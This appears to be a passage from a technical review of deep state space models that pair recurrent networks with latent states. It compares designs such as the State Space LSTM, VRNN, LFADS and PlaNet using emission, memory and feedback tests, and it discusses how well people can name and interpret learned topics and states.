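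Without a reference path, the number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with sequence length. The reference path avoids this requirement. If it is a draw from the exact posterior, the path the round produces is too, regardless of the number of particles. Repeated rounds also converge to the exact posterior under mild conditions, although this guarantee assumes the model's parameters stay fixed.

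In each round of training, the algorithm treats the sampled latent states as if they were data. It trains the LSTM to predict each state from those before it and re-estimates the emission model from the pairs of latent states and observations. It then samples new paths with the updated model. This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard method that alternates between inferring unobserved variables and fitting parameters. The computation grows linearly with the number of particles, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be slower than factored sampling.

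### What the experiments measured

Zheng and colleagues first tested the Gaussian version on four synthetic two-dimensional curves: a straight line, a sine wave, a circle and a spiral called a Swiss roll. They added noise to points along each curve, trained the model on the first 60% and had it predict the rest. A plain LSTM also generally followed the curves well, but its predictions depended more on getting the first few points right, while the State Space LSTM could return to the curve after a bad start.

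This is the only experiment in the paper with known true states, so it comes closest to testing whether the model recovers them. However, the paper shows the results only as plots and does not measure how closely the latent states matched the true positions. Zheng and colleagues also chose not to include velocity in the latent state, so if the model needs anything besides position to continue along a curve, the LSTM has to keep it in s_t.

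The other two experiments used the topic version and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word. Lower perplexity is better. A model that guessed evenly among 200,000 words would have a perplexity of 200,000. On Wikipedia articles of at least 500 words, Particle Gibbs gave lower perplexity than factored sampling in every comparison. It also assigned each word to fewer topics. The gap between the two methods narrowed as the number of documents grew.

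A plain LSTM with the same number of parameters did better than either, with a perplexity of 1942.26. Zheng and colleagues respond that the LSTM's computation at each step grows with the size of the vocabulary, while their model's grows with the number of topics, which is a reason to use their model when the vocabulary is very large. But on this data, the separation made predictions worse, even if it made the model easier to interpret.

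The click histories had 100,000 distinct items, and the model had 500 topics. Particle Gibbs made a much bigger difference here:

| Inference method | Perplexity, 500,000 users | Perplexity, 1 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Factored sampling | 2430 | 2254 |
| Particle Gibbs | 1464 | 1447 |

The reduction is 40% with the smaller group of users and 36% with the larger. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the factored assumption hurts results more here because clicks are less predictable than words, which follow rules of syntax. The table shows that sampling whole paths is better than sampling topics separately. They report no result for a plain LSTM on this data, so we can't tell whether a model with topics predicts clicks better than one without them.

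As evidence of interpretability, Zheng and colleagues present topics they inspected and one worked example, in which they plotted the particle paths for part of a Wikipedia article about a music album. At the start of training, the particles followed many different sequences of topics. After 100 passes through the data, they had settled on a few topics whose most probable words concerned music and time. Zheng and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model is flexible and still interpretable.

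Music is a sensible topic for an article about an album, but the narrowing paths show only that the model's uncertainty fell, which can happen even when the set of topics is poor. Zheng and colleagues didn't ask people to name the topics or pick out intruding words, as Chang and colleagues had done for topic models. They also didn't report whether a second training run would find the same topics. The example covers only z_t and doesn't explain how the LSTM predicts the next topic.

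### Ice cream and painting

Two years later, Zaheer and colleagues examined what the LSTM in Latent LSTM Allocation had learned about the order of topics. They trained the model on search histories and drew a graph with topics as nodes and the most probable transitions as arrows. Some arrows made sense, such as those between camping gear and hiking. Others linked ice cream to painting, and Zaheer and colleagues called these spurious.

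Zaheer and colleagues attribute the links to people who pursue several interests at once. A user might look up hiking trails, home improvements and dessert recipes in the same week, so the model learns that one follows another. An LSTM could in theory learn to connect each search to the last one on the same subject, but weeks may pass between them and the training signal fades over such gaps. They add that the latent topics, which make the states easier to name, also make their dynamics harder to learn because they complicate the objective that the training algorithm has to optimise.

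Their solution was a threading model, with a separate LSTM for each theme, such as camping or desserts. At each step, the model draws a theme from the user's mixture of themes. Only that theme's LSTM updates its state, and it predicts the next topic from the last topic in the same theme. If someone searches for tents, then cake recipes, then campsites three weeks later, the camping LSTM processes campsites directly after tents. All themes share the same set of topics.

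The resulting graphs were cleaner. Dessert and camping each had their own graph, and the model could distinguish camping basics, equipment and parks, where the earlier model had put many searches under "camping gear". Predictions also improved. Zaheer and colleagues inferred topics from the first 80% of each test user's history, had both models rank the queries most likely to come next, and measured precision, the proportion of top-ranked queries that were correct.

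| Model | Precision at 5 | Precision at 10 | Precision at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent LSTM Allocation | 0.174 | 0.151 | 0.139 |
| Threading model | 0.219 | 0.192 | 0.183 |

Making the LSTM bigger did not have the same effect. Zaheer and colleagues varied the state size from 50 to 500 in both models, and the threading model had lower perplexity throughout, especially on the search histories. They left out the plain LSTM because, they said, the trade-off was the same as in their earlier work.

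It is less clear that the ice cream link was an error. Some users probably did search for desserts and then for paint, in which case the link correctly described what they did. Zaheer and colleagues judged it spurious because the two topics don't share a theme, which is a judgment about meaning. The gain in precision supports modelling themes separately, but it doesn't show that each missing link was false. Zaheer and colleagues also judged which graphs were cleaner themselves, without a human study.

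A more basic limitation of the graphs as explanations of the LSTM is that each arrow gives the probability of one topic following another regardless of what came earlier. In the camping example above, the probability of moving on to hiking trails was 0.5 for one user and 0.1 for another because of what they had read before, and a single arrow can't show both values. The graph describes the LSTM roughly as if it were a hidden Markov model, although the reason for using an LSTM was to capture dependence on the longer past.

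The threading model reduces this problem by simplifying the dynamics within each theme, and the themes are another latent variable that a person can name. But it draws the themes independently at each step, so it doesn't model how a user moves between them. And with the 20 themes that worked best on search histories, it has 20 LSTM states to interpret instead of one.

### Later models and a test of topics

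*Causal Inference for Time series Analysis*, a 2021 survey, lists the State Space LSTM among nonlinear extensions of state space models. A similar arrangement appeared in finance, where Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *A long short-term memory stochastic volatility model*, put an LSTM over the latent volatility of asset prices. Volatility is the variance of returns, and nobody can observe it directly. In the notation used here, their model is

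x_t ~ N(0, exp(z_t)),  z_t = φ z_{t-1} + β_0 + β_1 s_t + noise

where x_t is the return in percent and φ is now a single number for how strongly volatility persists. The LSTM's input is the part of the previous log-volatility that this persistence does not explain.

The meaning of z_t is fixed in advance here because the emission model has nothing to learn. A value of 0 always means that returns have a standard deviation of 1%, and a value of 2 means about 2.7%, so nobody has to name the state by inspecting a list of words. The transition is also easier to decompose than in the State Space LSTM, since β_1 measures how much the LSTM contributes. If β_1 is zero (and the first step is set to match), the model reduces to the standard one, with only the persistence term.

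Nguyen and colleagues tested this on simulated data whose volatility followed a nonlinear rule. They estimated β_1 at 0.131, with a standard deviation of 0.047, which they interpret as strong evidence of nonlinear dependence and long memory. But the prior they chose for β_1 allows only positive values, so the estimate had to be positive. The comparison of overall fit is better evidence. The log marginal likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the data after averaging over its parameters, was −5457.8 for the model with the LSTM and −5468.3 for the standard model. This means the data were about 36,000 times as probable under the model with the LSTM. In real data, they found strong evidence of such effects in American and Australian share indices but not in the exchange rate between the US and Australian dollars.

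So β_1 can indicate that the LSTM matters, but not what it does. *Attentive State-Space Modeling of Disease Progression* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2019) handles memory differently. In its model of chronic disease, attention weights determine how much each part of a patient's past affects the next disease state. A doctor can see from these weights which earlier periods the model relied on, which a vector like s_t doesn't reveal, though a learned function still produces the weights.

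*Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models* (Zheng, Vafa and Blei, 2023) examined the separate question of whether topics add anything to an LSTM, using four models that combine the two. (This is Carolina Zheng, not the Xun Zheng of the State Space LSTM.) In these models, a recurrent network processes the words directly and a topic vector for the document adjusts its predictions. Because they don't separate dynamics from emission as the State Space LSTM does, the results bear on it only indirectly.

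Earlier papers had reported that the topics improved predictions. Zheng, Vafa and Blei found that many of those papers had compared their models with an LSTM that saw only the current sentence. On Associated Press news articles, such an LSTM had a perplexity of 65.0. One that saw all the earlier words in the document had 56.5, while two topic models of comparable size had 56.6 and 56.8. The other two topic models were no better than LSTMs of matching size, except in one result on film reviews, where a topic model had 64.8 against the LSTM's 66.6.

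The topics were often poor as well. An automatic score of how well a topic's words fit together ranges from −1 to 1. On the news articles, ordinary Latent Dirichlet Allocation scored 0.125. One of the combined models scored higher, at 0.176, but another scored −0.330, and a third failed to learn distinct topics. Adding a topic component to a neural network therefore doesn't guarantee topics that a person can name.

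Zheng, Vafa and Blei also trained a linear model to predict the topic proportions of the best combined model from the hidden state of the plain LSTM. On the news articles, the linear model explained 62% of the variance, compared with 13% when the LSTM had random weights. The plain LSTM had therefore learned much of the topic information without any topic variable. This doesn't show that the LSTM uses the information in the form the linear model extracts, and the linear model had to be trained on topic proportions from another model. The State Space LSTM represents topics as explicit variables, each with a word list.

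## Where other models place the recurrent network

In the State Space LSTM, the recurrent network runs over the latent states z_t. Other models use the network to infer the latent states, to set the coefficients of a simpler model, or to influence the observations directly. *LatentTrack* (2026) uses two of these designs as baselines and attributes most of the difference between them to where z_t enters the dynamics. Designers describe nearly all these models as combining recurrent networks with state space models, so readers can't tell from that description how much of a model's behaviour z_t accounts for.

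Three tests make the differences clear. They apply to the transition and emission models and leave the inference network aside:

- Emission test: once z_t is known, does nothing else affect x_t?
- Memory test: once z_t is known, do earlier latent states and observations add nothing to predictions of the future?
- Feedback test: does the transition avoid using past observations as input?

External inputs u_t, such as an agent's actions or the day of the week, don't count against a model because nobody expects the latent state to explain them. Premise 1 of the six-premise argument requires a model to pass the memory test. Naming a state by what it emits relies on the model passing the emission test. If a model fails the feedback test, a faulty sensor reading changes the model's future as well as an observer's estimate of it.

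### Recurrent networks used only for inference

Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag (2015), in *Deep Kalman Filters*, replaced the matrices of a linear dynamical system with neural networks. They wanted to estimate how a different treatment would have affected a patient, and they trained the model on the records of 8,000 diabetic and pre-diabetic patients over four and a half years. The latent state stands for the patient's condition, x_t for diagnoses and test results, and u_t for treatments:

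z_t ~ N(G(z_{t-1}, u_{t-1}), S(z_{t-1}, u_{t-1})),  x_t ~ p(x; F(z_t))

G, S and F are neural networks without memory (G and S can also take the time since the last step as an input). The model passes all three tests. In a follow-up, *Structured Inference Networks for Nonlinear State Space Models*, Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag (2016) called the same design without treatments a deep Markov model. They noted that adding links from x_t to z_{t+1} would bring it closer to the variational recurrent network described below. Those links would also make the model fail the feedback test.

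In Krishnan and colleagues' model, the recurrent network appears only in the inference network. Because z_{t-1} already summarises the past, the exact posterior of z_t depends only on z_{t-1} and the observations from step t onwards. The recurrent network therefore runs backwards from the end of the sequence. The model averages the network's state at step t with a transformed copy of z_{t-1} and computes the mean and variance of the approximate posterior from the result.

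Deleting the recurrent network after training would not change the generative model, but plots of patients' latent states depend on it. Krishnan and colleagues compared five versions of the network that used past observations, future observations or both. Two versions could produce different latent paths for the same patient under the same generative model.

### Variational and stochastic recurrent networks

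The variational recurrent neural network (VRNN) adds latent variables to a recurrent network for a different reason. Chung, Kastner and colleagues (2015), in *A Recurrent Latent Variable Model for Sequential Data*, argued that a network with randomness only in its output suits speech badly, since a speaker's vocal qualities affect the whole waveform in a consistent way. With s_t again holding information up to step t-1, their model is:

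s_t = RNN(s_{t-1}, x_{t-1}, z_{t-1}),  z_t ~ N(μ(s_t), σ²(s_t)),  x_t ~ p(x; h(z_t, s_t))

It fails all three tests because the emission model uses s_t as well as z_t, the recurrent state carries the history, and past observations enter the recurrent state.

Fraccaro, Sønderby and colleagues (2016), in *Sequential Neural Models with Stochastic Layers*, built a stochastic recurrent neural network (SRNN) by stacking a state space model on top of a recurrent network:

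s_t = RNN(s_{t-1}, u_t),  z_t ~ N(μ(z_{t-1}, s_t), σ²(z_{t-1}, s_t)),  x_t ~ p(x; h(z_t, s_t))

The "clear separation of deterministic and stochastic layers" that Fraccaro and colleagues describe is not a separation of transition from emission. Samples of z_t never enter the recurrent network, but the recurrent state s_t feeds both the transition and the emission model. The test results depend on the network's input, u_t. If u_t contains only external inputs, s_t carries information only from those inputs, and the model passes all three tests. In their experiments, they set u_t to x_{t-1}, so s_t summarises past observations and the model fails all three.

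Both groups measured how well their models predicted raw speech, cut into frames of 200 audio samples. The Blizzard data set has a single speaker, and TIMIT has 630. The numbers are average log-likelihoods per test sequence, so higher is better. For models with latent variables, the numbers are lower bounds.

| Model | Blizzard | TIMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, Gaussian output | 3,539 | −1,900 |
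| Recurrent network, output a mixture of Gaussians | 7,413 | 26,643 |
| VRNN with z_t drawn independently at each step | 8,933 | 28,340 |
| VRNN | 9,223 | 28,805 |
| SRNN | 11,991 | 60,550 |

Latent variables clearly improved prediction. But every model in the table has a recurrent state with a direct path to the output, so the comparison doesn't show how well a fully separated model would have predicted.

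The latent variables in these models may also represent something other than a system's state. Since s_t already contains the information from past observations, z_t only has to add what is missing from them. In two speech examples, Fraccaro and colleagues plotted the divergence between the approximate posterior and the transition model's prediction, and it rose whenever the sound changed. This suggests that z_t carries mainly new information. In the Blizzard model, z_t had 256 dimensions and the recurrent state had 2,048.

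Some users of the VRNN look for the system's state in the recurrent state s_t rather than in z_t. *Variational Recurrent Models for Solving Partially Observable Control Tasks* (2019) trains agents that cannot see everything relevant in their environment, and gives them the recurrent state of a modified VRNN to represent what they cannot see. Someone who examined only z_t would miss this representation.

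### A recurrent network that sets the coefficients

For forecasting quantities such as electricity use, Rangapuram, Seeger and colleagues (2018), in *Deep State Space Models for Time Series Forecasting*, kept the state space model linear. An LSTM reads external inputs such as the hour, the day or a product's price, and its output sets the model's coefficients at each step:

s_t = LSTM(s_{t-1}, u_t),  (F_t, g_t, a_t, b_t, σ_t) = Ψ(s_t)

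z_t = F_t z_{t-1} + g_t ε_t,  x_t = a_tᵀ z_{t-1} + b_t + σ_t ε_t

The observation depends on the latent state from one step earlier, which only shifts the index. Past observations never enter the LSTM, so the model passes all three tests given the external inputs. Both equations use the same symbol for noise. If it stands for a single draw, x_t reveals the shock to the state, but x_t is still not an input to the transition. Rangapuram and colleagues list practical benefits of keeping observations out of the network: the model handles noisy data better, missing values need no special treatment, and one run of the LSTM is enough for any number of simulated futures.

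The designer chooses the form of the equations, so each latent coordinate has a known meaning from the start. In a model of weekly patterns, each of seven coordinates corresponds to a day of the week. Rangapuram and colleagues call their method interpretable in the sense that a user can inspect and change the coefficients for each series.

They also tested whether the network could recover known parameters. They generated five groups of artificial daily series from the weekly model, each group with its own parameters, and gave the network each series' group as an input. The estimates became more accurate as the number of training series per group rose from 20 to 140. The average starting values of the seven coordinates were easy to recover, while the observation noise and the spread of the starting values were the hardest. Because the model already had the correct weekly structure, the experiment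 tests whether it can estimate parameter values, not whether it can discover what the coordinates should be.

The NeurIPS reviewer mentioned earlier objected to this model because a user can read Tuesday's coordinate but can't tell why the LSTM produced a given coefficient.

### LFADS: the recurrent state as the latent state

Latent Factor Analysis via Dynamical Systems (LFADS) is a model for recordings of many neurons at once. Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *LFADS*, designed it to estimate smooth firing rates on single trials from the neurons' spikes, the brief electrical pulses they emit. It generates spike counts with a GRU:

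s_t = GRU(s_{t-1}, v_t),  f_t = W s_t,  x_t ~ Poisson(exp(V f_t))

W and V are matrices, and the formula leaves out constant terms. The starting state s_0 and the inferred input v_t are both random. v_t represents influences that the model's dynamics cannot explain, such as signals from unrecorded neurons. Given s_0 and the inputs, s_t is fully determined. The recurrent state is itself the latent state, with no separate z_t.

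On this reading, the 2016 version of LFADS passes all three tests. A second recurrent network, the controller, uses the recorded spikes to work out v_t, but only as part of inference. LFADS passes the memory test because its inputs are independent from step to step. *BrainWideBench* (2026) describes a version in which each input depends on the one before, to keep the inputs smooth. The latest input then helps to predict the next one, so s_t is not quite enough to pass the memory test.

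The choice of what to plot also matters, because the factors f_t, a low-dimensional summary of the neural activity, completely determine the firing rates, but the next step depends on all of s_t. The factors therefore pass the emission test but generally fail the memory test. *Dynamical flexible inference of nonlinear latent factors and structures* accordingly treats the size of the GRU's state, 64 in its comparison, as the size of the model's dynamical memory.

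LFADS passes the tests, but its state s_t is still hard to interpret because it is an ordinary GRU state. To examine what such generators learn, Shah, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Improved interpretability in LFADS models using a learned, context-dependent per-trial bias*, simulated 192 neurons driven by a damped pendulum under eight strengths of gravity, with 125 trials for each. They looked for fixed points, states that the GRU maps to themselves. Standard LFADS had learned one cluster of fixed points shared by all the conditions, each with its own frequency of oscillation. The starting state had to set both the pendulum's position and the strength of gravity to simulate.

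Shah and colleagues added a second latent variable, a short vector that stays constant within a trial and enters the GRU as an input. Each trial then had a single fixed point, which moved along a smooth curve as gravity changed. They repeated the comparison on recordings from a monkey making 107 kinds of reach. The standard and new versions reconstructed the movements about equally well, with accuracies of 0.842 and 0.844, but only the new one had a single fixed point for each kind of reach.

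If s_t alone counts as the state, the new version fails the memory test, because earlier observations carry information about the constant vector. But the new version is still easier to interpret. Moving information out of the main state can help interpretability if the variable that receives it is simple enough to interpret.

### The recurrent state-space model

The Dreamer agents learn a world model, which predicts the results of their actions, and train inside it. Its basic design comes from an earlier agent called PlaNet. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, called the design a recurrent state-space model and split the state into two parts:

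s_t = RNN(s_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, u_{t-1}),  z_t ~ p(z; g(s_t)),  x_t ~ p(x; h(s_t, z_t))

Here x_t is a camera image and u_t is an action. Another model predicts the reward from s_t and z_t. In PlaNet, s_t was a GRU state with 200 units and z_t had 30 dimensions.

The model fails the emission test because the image depends on both s_t and z_t, and it fails the memory test because s_t holds the history. It passes the feedback test. Hafner and colleagues contrast it on this point with the VRNN, which has to generate each observation before predicting the next step, and this takes a lot of computation when the observations are images. During inference, information from an image can reach s_t only through a sampled z_t.

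If s_t and z_t together count as the latent state, the recurrent state-space model and the State Space LSTM both pass all three tests. But 200 of the 230 numbers in PlaNet's combined state are the units of a GRU. The VRNN would still fail the feedback test, because its next recurrent state also depends on x_t.

To check what the learned state contained, Hafner and colleagues froze a trained model and trained small neural networks to predict the simulator's true positions and velocities from the model's latent space. Most of this information was present, and the model could predict it further ahead than the agent needed for planning. They don't report separate results for s_t and z_t, so the test doesn't show which part held a given quantity. It also doesn't show that any single coordinate represents that quantity.

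### Comparing the models

The table applies the tests to z_t alone, except for LFADS, where s_t is the latent state.

| Model | Emission test | Memory test | Feedback test | Role of the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Kalman filter and deep Markov model | Passes | Passes | Passes | Inference only |
| State Space LSTM | Passes | Fails | Passes | Predicts z_t from earlier latent states |
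| VRNN | Fails | Fails | Fails | Feeds transition, emission and inference |
| SRNN, as tested on speech and music | Fails | Fails | Fails | Summarises past observations for transition, emission and inference |
| SRNN with external inputs only | Passes | Passes | Passes | Summarises external inputs |
| Rangapuram and colleagues' forecasting model | Passes | Passes | Passes | Sets coefficients from external inputs |
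| LFADS (2016) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Is the transition, and also performs inference |
| Recurrent state-space model | Fails | Fails | Passes | Carries memory and feeds the emission model |

Rangapuram and colleagues group the State Space LSTM with the VRNN because in both models the recurrent network determines how one latent state leads to the next. But the State Space LSTM passes two of the three tests, while the VRNN passes none.

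### What a side path hides

In the VRNN, the SRNN and the recurrent state-space model, the recurrent network's hidden state s_t feeds directly into the output, so the latent state z_t is only part of what produces the observation.

Suppose the thermostat model from earlier gains a recurrent state with a single number, s_t, and predicts a temperature change of 0.15 z_t − 0.05 + s_t °C a minute, where z_t is 1 for heating and 0 for idle. When s_t is 0, the predictions are the same as before. On a cold night s_t might be −0.12, and the room then cools by 0.02 °C a minute even in the heating state. Someone who had learned the meaning of "heating" from average temperatures would wrongly predict that the room gets warmer.

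Changing z_t from idle to heating still adds 0.15 °C in this example, because the two parts are added together. A neural emission model can combine them in any way, so the effect of changing z_t may depend on s_t. The effect can also vanish. *Benchmarking Generative Latent Variable Models for Speech* (2022) points out that a VRNN can learn to ignore some or all of its latent variable and pass information directly from one observation to the next through the recurrent state, which is one route to posterior collapse.

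Klushyn, Kurle and colleagues (2021) warn in *Latent Matters* that when a recurrent network drives the transition, the latent variables may not capture all the information about the system's state. A plot of z_t could then show a pendulum's position while its velocity, which determines where it goes next, is in the network's state s_t.

### Why designers add side paths

The main argument for a deterministic side path is that it helps the model retain information. When every transition adds noise, each step can degrade the information carried over from earlier steps. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that a purely random transition could learn to set some of its noise to zero and so preserve information exactly, but training may not find that solution. A deterministic path can carry information forward without added noise from the start of training.

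They compared the full model with one that had only a GRU and one that had only random transitions, on six simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged figure walk. Both parts of the state mattered on every task. They attribute the benefit of the deterministic part to longer memory, but the random part was even more important, and the agent did not learn without it. They present these comparisons as learning curves, without final scores for the reduced models. The full model's scores after 1,000 episodes were close to those from planning with the real simulator on some tasks and well below them on others:

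| Task | Full model | Planning with the real simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 821 | 850 |
| Reacher | 832 | 964 |
| Cheetah | 662 | 656 |
| Finger | 700 | 825 |
| Cup | 930 | 993 |
| Walker | 951 | 994 |

The version with only random transitions is the closest of the three to a deep Kalman filter and would pass all three tests, so the experiment suggests that full separation hurts performance. Part of the drop may come from the difficulty of training, since a smoother activation function improved this version, while the full model worked well with either function.

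Xu and Chen (2021), in *Deep Switching State Space Model (DS3M) for Nonlinear Time Series Forecasting*, argue that a direct path from the recurrent state to the output can also help interpretation. Their model's output depends directly on a recurrent state s_t, a continuous latent state and a discrete latent variable for the current regime, such as an economic boom or a recession. They reason that without the path from s_t, the continuous latent state would have to encode everything, including leftover effects of the past, while with it each variable can represent a different aspect of the data. They report that the regimes their model found lasted longer than those from competing models and agreed better with known facts.

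The longer regimes may be due more to Xu and Chen's decision to make the next regime depend only on the current one. They expect other influences to cause needless switching. The direct path allows s_t and z_t to take different roles but doesn't force them to. The same is true of the recurrent state-space model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, summarises the model as having a deterministic state that carries memory and a random state that captures uncertainty. But the equations also allow z_t to carry memory, since each z_t feeds the next recurrent state, and s_t can influence the image without z_t.

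## How the emission model gives a state its meaning

Wherever a model places its recurrent network, anyone naming a latent state has to rely mainly on what it emits. Premise 2 of the six-premise argument is that these emissions are enough to work out what the state means, but whether they are depends largely on the form of the emission model.

### Word lists, loading matrices and neural decoders

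Topics are the easiest to interpret, because only one is active at each step and a person can read their word lists one at a time.

A continuous latent state is harder because all its coordinates affect the observation at once. With a linear emission model, x_t = C z_t + noise, the effects simply add up. The matrix C is called a loading matrix, and each of its columns shows how one coordinate affects every reading. Here is an invented example for a house with four electricity meters, which record kilowatts above or below average:

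| Reading | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Hot water | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Cooking | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Lighting | 0.2 | 0.3 |

According to the first column, one more unit of coordinate 1 adds 1.5 kW of heating and 0.2 kW of lighting and changes nothing else, so "cold, dark weather" would be a reasonable name for that coordinate. Coordinate 2 mostly adds cooking and hot water, so it probably represents people being at home. If the state is (2, 1), heating is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 3.1 kW above average. A unit of coordinate 1 has the same effect whatever the value of coordinate 2, so the same interpretation of the column applies to every state.

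A neural emission model, often called a decoder, has no such columns. Suppose the heating turns itself down when the house is empty. A decoder can learn that cold weather adds 1.5 kW when people are at home and 0.3 kW when they are out, which is more accurate than the table above. But the effect of coordinate 1 now depends on coordinate 2. We can calculate a loading matrix that holds close to one state, but other states will have different ones. We can also try many latent values and inspect the outputs. Trying ten values for each coordinate gives a manageable 100 outputs with two coordinates, but ten billion with ten.

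### A linear emission with a neural transition

Wu, Matteson and Wells (2022), in *Interpretable Latent Variables in Deep State Space Models*, argue that neural decoders make the latent variables of earlier models, such as the deep Kalman filter and the VRNN, very difficult to interpret. Their own forecasting model has a neural transition but a linear emission mean:

s_t = GRU(s_{t-1}, x_{t-1}, u_t)

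z*_t ~ N(μ(s_t, z_{t-1}), σ(s_t, z_{t-1})),  z_{t,i} = r_{t,i} z*_{t,i}

x_t ~ N(C z_t, σ_x(z_t))

The functions μ, σ and σ_x are neural networks, and r_{t,i} is a scale factor for coordinate i. The model passes the emission test because x_t depends only on z_t. It fails the memory and feedback tests because the GRU carries the history and takes in past observations. The emission isn't entirely linear. A coordinate with zero loading doesn't affect the mean, but it can still change the size of the noise.

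The scale factors come from a shrinkage prior, a distribution that puts most of its probability near zero but leaves room for a few large values:

r_{t,i} = c τ λ_{t,i} / √(c² + τ² λ_{t,i}²)

τ sets the overall amount of shrinkage, λ_{t,i} varies between coordinates and time steps, and c is an upper limit on the scale. With τ = 0.1 and c = 2, a typical λ of 1 gives a scale of 0.10, so the coordinate stays close to zero. Under the prior, λ exceeds 100 only about 0.6% of the time. A λ of 100 gives a scale of 1.96, compared with 10 without the limit. The aim is to have fewer active coordinates to interpret.

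Wu and colleagues compare their latent variables to the random effects in a linear mixed model, a standard statistical tool. In a study of exam results, for example, a school's random effect is the amount by which its pupils tend to score above or below average. The arithmetic is similar because both models add up effects. But the exam analyst already knows which pupils attend which school, so each effect has a name before the analysis starts. Wu and colleagues' model has to learn both C and z_t during training, so any names must be assigned afterwards.

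A simulation tested whether the model could recover two latent variables. The response was the first variable plus half the second, plus noise. The model was trained on 2,560 sequences and then forecast 128 others. The model's 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value 90% of the time, contained 88.4% of the responses but only 70.3% of the true latent values.

Wu and colleagues present this as a success in recovering the latent variables, but the intervals missed the latent values about three times as often as they should have. The predicted responses can still be accurate because errors in the latent variables can cancel out. If the first estimate is 1 too high and the second is 2 too low, the predicted response doesn't change. Wu and colleagues also don't explain how they matched the learned coordinates to the true ones, which matters because a linear emission alone doesn't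 fix the rotation of the latent axes.

On real data, they forecast hourly electricity use for 370 customers and hourly occupancy for 440 freeway lanes in San Francisco, 48 hours ahead. Normalised deviation is the total absolute error divided by the total of actual values, and RMSE is a similar measure that gives more weight to large errors. Lower is better for both. ARIMA is a classical statistical method, and DeepAR forecasts with a recurrent network alone.

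| Model | Electricity, deviation | Electricity, RMSE | Traffic, deviation | Traffic, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.342 | 0.892 | 0.372 | 1.324 |
| DeepAR | 0.079 | 0.661 | 0.178 | 0.433 |
| Rangapuram and colleagues' model | 0.082 | 0.674 | 0.185 | 0.456 |
| Wu and colleagues' model | 0.071 | 0.502 | 0.125 | 0.373 |

The new model's deviation is 32% lower than that of Rangapuram and colleagues' model on traffic and 13% lower on electricity, where the error bars overlap (0.071 ± 0.005 against 0.082 ± 0.008). A model with a linear emission can therefore forecast well. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the linear emission, because the models also differ in their priors and in whether the network takes in past observations.

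Wu and colleagues trained a version with a neural decoder for another experiment, which measured how setting the smallest latent values to zero affected the forecasts. They write that zeroing the smallest half in the linear version "only decreases forecasting error by 4.9%". They probably meant "increases", since both their description of the experiment and the figure's caption refer to increases in error. If so, half of the latent values contribute little to the forecasts. With the neural decoder, the size of a latent value was a less clear guide to its importance.

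Knowing which coordinates matter doesn't tell us what to name them. The model had 30 latent coordinates for electricity and 20 for traffic, and none of them are named in the paper. The form of the data may be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues scale and sample each series separately, which suggests that x_t is a single number. C would then be a single row of weights, and every coordinate would only raise or lower the same number. The house's coordinates were easy to name because each affected a different combination of meters.

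Wu and colleagues describe the model by Rangapuram and colleagues as arguably the most interpretable of the earlier deep state space models, but object that its coefficients can change at every step. Their own C is fixed, but a user of the older model still knows which coordinate stands for Tuesday, because its designers decided that in advance.

### Testing names on people

The best evidence on whether people can name learned states comes from topic models. Most of these have no dynamics, but they have the same kind of emission as the State Space LSTM.

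A topic can fit the data and still include words that people think don't belong. In the intruder study by Chang and colleagues, one topic's five most probable words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". When the researchers added an intruder word and asked participants to find it, 87.5% picked "taxis" instead.

A good name for a state must also fit the cases in which the model infers that state. To test this, Chang and colleagues showed people the title and opening of an article along with four topics, three to which the model assigned high probability for that article and one to which it assigned low probability. People's judgments matched the models' topic assignments well on narrow subjects such as the Lindy Hop, a dance, but poorly on the encyclopedia article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce. Again, the model that generally predicted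 unseen text best did worst on this test.

Human studies are expensive, so researchers usually rely on automated coherence scores, which are high when a topic's main words often occur near one another in a large collection of text. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) surveyed forty papers on neural topic models. All of them claimed more coherent topics, but none included a systematic human evaluation. The study then compared three models, with at least fifteen people judging each topic. One neural model clearly scored highest on the standard automated measure. People found intruders more easily in its topics but gave higher ratings to those of Latent Dirichlet Allocation. Even with the best automated scores, about a fifth of the significant differences between sets of topics did not appear in the human judgments.

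One weakness of the intruder test is that whether people can name a state can depend on what they already know. One topic in the same study included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", and only 23% of people found the intruder. The words come from property listings in the *New York Times*, so a regular reader might have named the topic immediately.

Automated scores are unreliable, however, even when the human judges are trained in the subject. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) asked philosophy students to find the intruder in topics that six models had learned from philosophy of science journals. A random guess would be right 20% of the time. Top2Vec had the highest coherence scores, between 0.72 and 0.80, but the lowest human accuracy, at 69%. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence, between 0.52 and 0.62, and the highest accuracy, at 90%.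 The confidence intervals were wide. Some models also got easier intruders by chance, but correcting for the difference in difficulty did not change the ranking.

To test whether people could tell topics apart, Prouteau and colleagues also showed them eight words and asked whether the words came from one topic or two. Top2Vec did best on this test. A set of states can therefore be easy to distinguish but hard to name individually. In a sequence model, it matters that states are both easy to name and easy to distinguish, because a history of states is uninformative if several of them would get the same name.

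A more demanding test is to have people apply the names they choose. In *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025), participants wrote a label for a topic after seeing its keywords and some typical documents, then rated how well seven other documents fitted that label. Latent Dirichlet Allocation did at least as well as two newer models. Participants agreed closely on Wikipedia articles (0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less on summaries of US legislation (0.31).

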